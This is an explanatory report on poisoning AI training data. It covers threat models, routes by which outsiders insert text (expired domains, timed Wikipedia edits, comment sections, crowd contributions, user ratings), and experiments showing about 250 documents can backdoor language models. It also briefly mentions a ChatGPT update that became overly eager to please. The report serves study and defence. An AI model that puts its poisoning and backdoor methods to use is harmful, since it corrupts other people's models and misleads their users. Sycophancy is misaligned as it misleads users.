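# Poisoning other people's AI training data, and the legal and ethical limits on it

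## What data poisoning is and who is involved

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering examples in an AI system's training data so that the trained system behaves as the poisoner wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers gather most of the training text from the open web, where almost anyone can publish.

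### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. It starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the model works through examples during training, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After enough rounds, the weights reflect patterns in the examples. For example, a model that has processed enough 19th-century romantic poetry can recognise new poems in that style and write some of its own.

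Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some influence over the model. In the 2008 attack on spam filters that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, the attackers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. The filter trained on those messages as examples of spam, so it learned to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block genuine mail. The attackers did this without changing the filter's code, because the filter learned correctly from the messages they sent.

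The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficient amount of text for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion tokens. No developer could write or even read that much, so developers rely on crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training set, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. Few developers of the largest models publish comparable details, so the mix of sources behind most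 commercial chatbots is unknown.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample answers written by people or pairs of answers with the better one marked. It shapes how the model responds, including which requests it refuses. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect these examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source contributors and have trouble vetting them.

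### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means intentionally changing a model by altering its training data, with an effect that appears in the model after training. The training itself runs as its designers planned. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that the manipulation makes standard learning procedures inadvertently serve an adversary's objective.

Poisoning is deliberate, which separates it from ordinary bad data. The web is full of errors, jokes and prejudice, and models absorb some of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, class the resulting false answers as mainly a reliability problem because there is no attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. In practice, poisoned text is difficult to tell apart from a merely noisy collection, as *Extending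 the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. A developer who finds a thousand false pages therefore has to judge intent largely by who posted them, when, and from how many accounts.

Poisoning in this sense requires an intent to alter a model, but that intent need not be malicious. Some artists use poisoning tools on their own pictures to protect their copyright. A propagandist who writes only for human readers is not poisoning data, even if a crawler later copies the text and a model picks up the slant. In Graf and colleagues' comparison of the two, the poisoner uses the propagandist's methods of mass distribution but writes text for crawlers to collect and models to train on.

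Tampering with a model's weights or training code is a different attack from data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning when the attacker controls the model and its parameters. For example, an attacker might publish a ready-made model with a hidden flaw for other developers to build on. Both attacks may cause the same harm to users of the finished product, but model poisoning requires control over the model or something in its supply chain, while data poisoning can start with a comment posted on a website.

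### The hot-dog hoax

People most often overlook the third feature, an effect that training has built into the model, and a hoax from early 2026 shows why. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He cited a nonexistent South Dakota championship and ranked himself first. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat them as fact.

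The chatbots in Germain's story were almost certainly reading the web page when they answered, not drawing on training data. A day is far too short for a developer to crawl the web, filter the results, pretrain a large model and release it. The answers also seemed to change when Germain edited the page. Some chatbots had treated it as a possible joke, but after Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to give it more weight for a while. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who quotes Germain's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), therefore named the wrong attack when he wrote that all it takes to poison training data is to create a website.

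Search ranking also mattered. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page naming herself champion, but it failed to displace Germain's. He attributed this mainly to his page's higher search ranking, helped by his BBC article and several blog posts that repeated the story. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* described the stunt as a modern version of search engine optimisation, the practice of pushing a page up the rankings. That description is better because the chatbots looked up the page when a user asked and put its contents into their answers, a technique known as retrieval.

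Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two routes by what the attacker controls. One is "training data control" and the other is "resource control", meaning control of documents that a model reads while it is in use. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the false answer should disappear once the page drops out of the search results. A poisoned model, however, keeps its behaviour after the page is gone, and Graf and colleagues warn that the repair may require training a new model from scratch. The same page can take both routes. If a crawler has since copied Germain's page into a training set, the joke may still affect a model's weights.

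Schneier's title is understandable, because specialists also use the words loosely. Even Vassilev and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents in the collection that a retrieval system searches.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Security researchers state one before they report a result, because an attack that works only for an employee with access to the training servers is little help to a model owner judging the risk from strangers on the web.

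Attackers vary in how much they know about the system they target, from everything to almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows little beyond what any user can observe. The early attacks on worm detectors and spam filters were white-box, so they are good evidence that poisoning is possible but weaker evidence that an outsider could have done it. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study knows much less and cannot tell which pages a crawler will visit, though some developers publish the tools they use to filter their data.

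The attacker's access matters at least as much. Graf and colleagues assume an ordinary web user who cannot access the training code, dataset or weights, and whose influence is therefore indirect and dependent on chance. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning, gives the attacker more access. This attacker can insert a small number of instruction-and-response pairs into a fine-tuning set, but cannot alter the base model, the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the instructions the model receives in use.

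*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as especially worrying because an outsider can reach it by putting text on the web, while attacks on later stages need access that ordinary web users lack. This contrast is fair for a company that writes its fine-tuning data in-house, but weaker where the data comes from crowd workers or volunteers, who are neither outsiders nor insiders.

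The attacker's budget covers money, time and the number of examples they can place. Researchers have often expressed this budget as a poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. The AI company Anthropic considers percentages unrealistic for pretraining, because training sets grow with the models and a fixed share soon amounts to more text than any attacker would plant. In its joint experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

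### What a poisoner may want

The crudest goal is general degradation, which means making the model worse at its whole job. The attack on the spam filter had this goal. Flipping the labels on training examples, so that the model learns from wrong answers, can have the same effect but may require changing a large share of the training set. Owners usually notice because the model's scores on routine tests drop.

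A targeted error is harder to spot because the poisoner changes the output only for a few chosen inputs or one kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker wants every answer of a certain kind to contain a chosen name or term. The benchmark also requires the model to do its other work about as well as a clean model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* uses a common measure of poisoning, the loss of accuracy compared with a similar unpoisoned model. This measure suits general degradation but could easily miss an attack designed to leave accuracy intact.

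A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Researchers demonstrated the first one in 2017 with an image classifier that gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small patch on it. Others later made facial recognition systems respond to sunglasses and earrings. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase that makes the model produce gibberish, write a false summary or abandon its safety rules. A backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can get the trigger to the trained model, though not necessarily by typing it in. Anthropic suggests that a trigger on a web page could disable models that retrieve the page.

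Poisoners may also want to slant what a model appears to believe. Graf and colleagues studied this with pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna. They added short texts to the training data that favoured one company in the pair for reasons such as safety or cost. They then tested whether the model gave new sentences favouring that company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger, and users would not recognise its effect as a malfunction, because a slanted answer about which company to trust looks like an ordinary opinion.

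The last goal is to leak private data. Anthropic gives the example of a model that reveals sensitive information when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. The information might come from the training set or from documents the model can access while running, such as a company's internal files. This goal overlaps with the backdoor, because the attacker uses a backdoor to get the data.

### Who is involved

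Suppose a local newspaper lets readers comment under its articles. One reader posts a false claim that a local surgeon has lost her licence, hoping chatbots will repeat it. A non-profit crawls the newspaper's site and turns the pages into a public training set, which a company uses to train a chatbot. Months later, a patient asks the chatbot about nearby surgeons, reads the claim in its answer and chooses another surgeon.

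The reader is the author of the poisoned text. The newspaper is the data holder, because it controls the site the text came from, and the non-profit is the dataset maintainer. The company is the model owner, and the patient is the user. The surgeon is the person described in the data. She may have the most to lose, even though she may never have dealt with any of the others.

Control over what happens to the comment is also divided. In Graf and colleagues' account, the site's owner controls whether outsiders can write on a page, the crawler's operator controls what the crawl captures, and the developer controls what is kept after filtering. The comment's author controls none of these steps. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, in most cases, no single entity controls all the data behind a large model. Some datasets are only lists of links to other people's servers, so even the maintainer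 does not hold the content. The firm that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model, for example, takes on whatever that model has learned.

One person or business can also fill several roles. Germain was the author and data holder of his hot-dog page. A business that fine-tunes its own model on its own customer records is the data holder, dataset maintainer and model owner, but its customers are still the people described. This is also why permission has to be checked for each role. The newspaper invites readers to write on its page through its comment form, though a criminal court may or may not treat that as permission. The newspaper cannot consent for the company whose model the comment changes, or for the surgeon.

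## How an outsider's data gets into a training set

The newspaper reader who lied about the surgeon never touched the chatbot developer's computers. Most research on poisoning used to skip the question of how an outsider's data gets into a training set. Researchers assumed that an attacker controlled some share of the set and measured the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a stranger with little money could get examples into a real dataset at all. They found two ways to do it, and later researchers have found more.

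### Publishing on one's own site

Anyone who rents web hosting can publish a page without anyone's approval. Only the crawler's operator and the developer can keep it out of a training set, and the outsider cannot make either of them accept it.

An outsider can improve the odds of getting data into a training set by publishing a lot of it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points to troll farms, organisations that mass-produce false web content and already reach millions of people every month. The paper argues that a model may absorb more of this material than a person would, because repetition doesn't bore it. Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers, also depends on people using sites they control.

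Developers have no simple defence against this route. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general crawl of the web has no trusted earlier copy to compare a page with, and no editor to check for malicious changes. Legitimate pages also change completely from one month to the next. Developers could require a claim to appear on many unrelated sites before accepting it, which would force an attacker to control more sites. But that would also exclude true information that only one site has published, such as a local newspaper's own reporting.

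### Taking over a lapsed web address

LAION-400M, an image dataset released in 2021, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with a caption for each. Maintainers publish lists like this because storing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download each image from its original site, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list.

By then a different image may be at the same address. Carlini and colleagues use the name "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the maintainer saw one image and the developer receives another. They concentrated on domain names, which people rent and must renew. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and control what appears at every address under it, including those a dataset still lists. Only the company that sells domain names could refuse the buyer, and it will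 usually sell to whoever pays. The buyer can't add addresses to the list or change the captions, but can change the images.

At July 2023 prices, buying expired domains for $60 a year or less would have given someone control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05%. Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. Even new lists were exposed, because domains could lapse while a list was being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

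This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people still downloaded them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images listed on the domains they held for that dataset. Even so, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the rule excluded anyone who spread the work over several machines or wanted only part of a dataset. The researchers could not tell from the log what the downloaders did with the images, and some may never have trained a model that anyone else used.

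Controlling only the images was enough to change a model. On a private copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 images for each target, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model mislabeled the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. In a second test, the team tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene and succeeded for about 90% of them.

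### Evidence of real attacks on image lists

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this route by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M.

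The CC3M result is stronger than the LAION-400M result because the team had the original CC3M images to compare. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the originals. More than 4 million domains were serving at least one changed image, so they inspected a sample of a few thousand. That search could have missed a small, careful attack, and the last snapshot they examined dates from August 2022. Still, they found nobody using the route, which is notable because it had been open for years and cost very little.

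### How far maintainers have closed the gap

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, so developers can discard any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

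The check stops the attack, but it is optional, and developers have a reason to skip it. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Many websites resize or recompress their pictures, which is harmless but changes the fingerprint. A developer who requires matching fingerprints therefore loses about two-thirds of the dataset. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, and none included fingerprints.

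The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so reveals no flaw in the protections. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked them. The reviewers are right that the flaw isn't deep, but an attacker only needs developers to skip the check. Developers can now fix the weakness if they accept losing some data, but those who don't remain vulnerable.

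### Editing a shared resource

Anyone with a web browser can edit Wikipedia. Volunteer editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots for developers to download. If a false edit is on the page when a snapshot is made, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor deletes it from the live site a minute later.

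Carlini and colleagues call the attack "frontrunning" because the attacker edits an article just before it is copied. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order and published its progress, so an attacker could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They based this on the prediction errors and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undid changes.

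The 6.5% figure is better understood as the chance that a single edit gets through, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. To poison 6.5% of all articles, an attacker would have to vandalise every article on the site within a day or so. They acknowledge that account blocks and limits on editing speed would probably prevent this. The estimate is cautious in one respect, since it allows only one attempt per article.

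Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because their snapshots were taken on a more predictable schedule. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, since they have less other text to use.

Fingerprints don't help here, because the bad edit is in the official copy. Carlini and colleagues proposed two other fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit. It could also wait a day before releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections trusted editors make by then. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

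Wikimedia has since moved from two snapshots a month to one, in January 2026, and introduced a new type of export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public engineering tracker. The engineers described the new files as more stable and did not mention poisoning, so they apparently made the change for other reasons. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but the date is still easy to predict. An engineer replying to The Anome's bug report *SQL metadata files problem* explained that the accompanying database files now come out on the 1st of each month.

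The new exports may be harder to frontrun. Wikimedia builds them from an internal table that it updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025), so the old predictions about individual articles may no longer hold. However, the older system still produces the standard file of article text, and in early 2026 Wikimedia had no plan to retire it. The published descriptions of these changes mention neither of the proposed repairs, so the weakness may remain.

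### Posting on someone else's site

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published a study of a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. An outsider only needs to post a comment, which sometimes requires creating an account.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would get past the site's owner, the crawler and the developer's filters. They simulated the process on archived pages because posting poison on live sites could have harmed their users.

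| Stage | Who controls it | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | Site owner | 3.4% |
| The comment is in the text taken from the page | Crawler's operator and developer | 71.9% |
| The page survives the developer's filters | Developer | 5.5% |
| All three stages | | 0.13% |

The team got the first number by searching 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the program that extracted the text for Dolma 3, the open training set described earlier. This program discards menus and other clutter, and it also discarded more than a quarter of the comments.

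The third number combines the pass rates of three filters, also taken from Dolma 3. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter then kept 40.4% of the remainder, because Dolma 3 is mainly in English, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so whether a page passed depended mostly on the rest of its content and little on the poison.

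Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured stages support the lower number. At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need to try nearly 200,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which was enough for a simple backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

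### What the comment estimate assumes

The 3.4% includes all pages with a comment section, even those that wouldn't accept a stranger's comment. In a related count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, allowed people to post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the estimate falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Accounts are often easy to create, so the practical figure is probably between the two.

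The estimate also leaves out much of what site owners do to stop spam. The team showed that automated comments worked on their own test copy of WordPress with default settings. WordPress is the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but real sites may use spam filters or human moderators that an archived page doesn't show. The simulation inserts each comment directly into the archived copy, so it doesn't account for moderators deleting comments before the crawler arrives. The 0.13% estimate is therefore probably too high for an attack on live sites.

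Graf and colleagues compare their result with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more of the data than all of Wikipedia does. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the attacker posts on every page with a comment section. The comment figure is also a share of crawled pages, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering shrinks the total, so the comment figure would be higher if both were measured the same way.

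A fairer comparison would use the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could reach. If 6.5% of malicious edits get into a snapshot, even someone who attacked every article would affect only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Even the 0.03% estimate for comments is higher than that. Comment sections therefore still matter more than Wikipedia, although the exact ratio means little.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, a step that the 0.13% doesn't include. When Graf and colleagues tried this, slanted claims about a company survived in 65% of the documents, but strings of random characters survived in only about 1%. The trigger for a backdoor that disables safety rules survived in 7%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the strange text that many backdoors need, but far fewer ordinary false sentences.

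Nobody has fixed this weakness across the web, but several measures could reduce it. Site owners can require accounts or limit how fast people post. Developers can strip out comments or assess them separately from the article. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page over time and treating newly added comments with more suspicion. Each of these measures would also exclude some genuine comments, which are a useful record of how people write and argue.

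### Why advertisements failed as a route

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. This suggests that buying ads is a poor way to get text into training data drawn from the archive, even though automated ad networks sell space on thousands of sites whose owners don't approve each advertisement.

A web page usually arrives with an empty advertising slot and a short program that fetches the advertisement when a person opens the page in a browser. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so 93% of the slots in the archive were empty. Most of the others were impossible to classify, and a few held images without text.

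Some crawlers do run the programs on a page, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most advertising slots now filled, but 76% of the advertisements sat inside a frame that the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page, so their words never entered the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. It was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray bits of code. Ad networks isolate advertisements for other reasons, and this protects training data only by accident. The result doesn't apply to sponsored articles, which publishers choose and place in the page themselves.

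### Contributing to a public dataset

Some datasets accept examples directly from volunteers or paid crowd workers. The dataset's maintainer can review each contribution before accepting it. An outsider needs only an account and a contribution that looks useful.

This route gives an attacker unusual control because a contributor may write the whole example, including both the question and the answer that a model should learn to give. By comparison, the buyer of a lapsed domain can replace an image but not its caption, and a commenter can't choose the article above the comment. The contributor's example is also already formatted for fine-tuning and doesn't have to get past a crawler.

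Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues measured how often a malicious contribution would succeed. Carlini and colleagues assume that maintainers are honest and that attackers can't add anything to the list. They warn that developers take this honesty on trust, and suggest a public log of each dataset's contents so that outsiders could notice if someone hijacked a maintainer's account and gave different files to different people.

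### Giving feedback to a system that retrains on it

A chatbot's users can also supply training data. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. It began to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which notes that its earlier chatbot XiaoIce was already talking with some 40 million people in China.

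Tay is a famous example of data poisoning, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* classes it as one, but there is little public evidence that it was. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and did not explain how it worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay repeated offensive phrases when users told it to and also added them to its vocabulary. This was poisoning only if Tay learned from the phrases and later used them with other people; if it only repeated them, users were misusing a badly designed feature.

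Modern developers usually collect feedback first and retrain later, which gives them time to check the feedback. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. The company suspected that this change, combined with others, had helped make the model too eager to please. Nobody had attacked the model, but the episode confirms that ordinary users' ratings can be used to train a major commercial model.

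*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could exploit such ratings. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers, but only the model writes the answers used in training. This is the least access of any attacker described here. Even so, a few hundred malicious ratings taught a small open model false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits, with little effect on its general ability.

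In a different test, the researchers put their own examples straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then gave the planted falsehood as its answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Poisoned examples made up 10% of a set of only 2,000. One user of a popular chatbot would supply a far smaller share of the ratings, and the provider could limit how many it accepts from each account. Hillel and colleagues have shown that ratings can change the factual content of a model's answers as well as their tone, but not that a single person could do this to ChatGPT.

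### What is unknown about commercial models

All these estimates come from open datasets and open models, because researchers can't inspect closed ones. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact sources of its training data as of August 2025. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the major AI companies' crawlers may visit different pages than Common Crawl does, and that filters other than Dolma 3's could give a different result.

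The figure for a commercial model could be higher or lower than 0.13%. It would be close to zero if the company removed all comments before training. It could be higher if the company trained on many languages, because it would keep pages that Dolma 3's language filter rejects. Companies may also buy licensed text or give some sources extra weight, so a document's share of the dataset doesn't always match its share of training.

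Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, because a poisoner can't look up whether a comment got through. Graf and colleagues note that openly published data gives an attacker more information to use. But when they had a language model repeatedly rewrite comments using feedback from the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often. Secrecy also hinders other people. The surgeon in the newspaper example could ask the paper to delete the false comment, but she couldn't check whether a company had already trained on it.

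## How poisoned examples change a model, and how many it takes

The false comment about the surgeon would be one short text in a training set that may hold trillions of tokens. Whether it could affect the chatbot depends on how training uses examples to adjust the model's weights, and on how many similar texts the model is trained on.

### The standard formula

Researchers usually write data poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

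choose D_p to maximise A(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L(θ; D_clean ∪ D_p)

The second half describes ordinary training. θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. "Argmin" means the value of θ that makes the loss smallest, so θ* is the set of weights the owner ends up with. D_clean is the data the owner meant to use, D_p is the poisoned data, and ∪ combines them into one training set. The owner trains on both without knowing that D_p is there.

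The first half is the poisoner's problem, where A scores how well the finished model meets the poisoner's goal. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), A can be any objective, measured on whichever inputs the poisoner cares about. It could be the model's error rate on everyday inputs for general degradation, or how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is present for a backdoor.

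The poisoner chooses only D_p, and the owner runs the training. Training changes the weights in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that if the gradient from the poisoned examples points the same way as the poisoner's goal, every step the owner takes to fit those examples also serves that goal. The poisoner therefore doesn't need to touch the training code.

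The formula is very hard to solve exactly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that train a model on poisoned examples, adjust the examples, and train again. Early researchers could do this only for simple models. Someone who posts comments on news sites could not afford to pretrain a large language model even once.

In the language-model experiments described below, the researchers therefore wrote or generated plausible examples and checked whether they worked, instead of searching for the best possible D_p. Their results show how many examples were enough, but a better-designed attack might need fewer.

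### How a few examples teach a rare association

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A developer fine-tunes a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then puts a short phrase in front of some training questions and changes the answers so that the model agrees with the user. Afterwards, when a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model still answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the phrase comes before the question.

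The attack success rate is how often the model misbehaves on prompts that contain the trigger, and clean accuracy is how often it answers ordinary prompts correctly. In this example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy at about 88%, the same as before the poisoning.

Both can be high at once because the loss covers all the examples together. The ordinary examples never contain the phrase, so they have little effect on what the model does after it. The poisoned examples always pair the phrase with the same behaviour, so the model can fit them by changing its behaviour only after the phrase. Changing it elsewhere would raise the loss on the ordinary examples, which are far more numerous. This explanation is informal and doesn't predict how many poisoned examples are enough.

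The best-known test case is a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document starts as normal text and turns into random tokens after the trigger. The opening looks like the rest of the training set, so only the trigger predicts the gibberish. Researchers like this backdoor because they can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

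In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) measure gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is. A perplexity above 100 means the average token had less than a 1% chance of being chosen. Their poisoned models gave gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, but produced it no more often than unpoisoned models when the trigger was absent.

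### The 250-document result

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether a gibberish backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount.

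The team also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran each version three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the successfully poisoned models finished with rises of more than 200.

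The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Their share of the smallest model's training data was about 22 times as large.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
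| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. It would have needed about 5,400 if the poisoning rate decided the outcome and 250 were just enough for the smallest model.

With 250 poisoned documents, the effect varied with model size. Anthropic's charts show that by the end of training, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so their threshold may be only a little above 100. The team didn't test any totals between 100 and 250.

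### Why researchers had used percentages

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens per trillion. They trained all their models, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Because the dataset size never changed, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together, so the experiment could not show which one mattered.

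If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, each new model with a larger training set would be harder to poison. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a share of 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't protect the owner, and it gives the attacker more places to plant text.

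Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another test they started from three points in Pythia's training, including one about a quarter of the way through and one almost at the end. Each time, the backdoor worked after four batches of poison, regardless of how much clean text had come before. One of the poisoned models later scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

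The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This exception should matter little for poison from the open web, which would normally be scattered through the training set.

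### Where the poisoning rate still matters

A poisoner who wants to make a model worse at everything does depend on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their results roughly fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here ε (epsilon) is the poisoning rate, and Δ (delta) is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both depend on model size and training stage.

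A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. When the training data is poisoned, the owner minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poisoned loss. A model trained only on clean data sits at the lowest point of the clean loss, and a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to ε. Near that point, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the poisoning rate should quadruple the damage.

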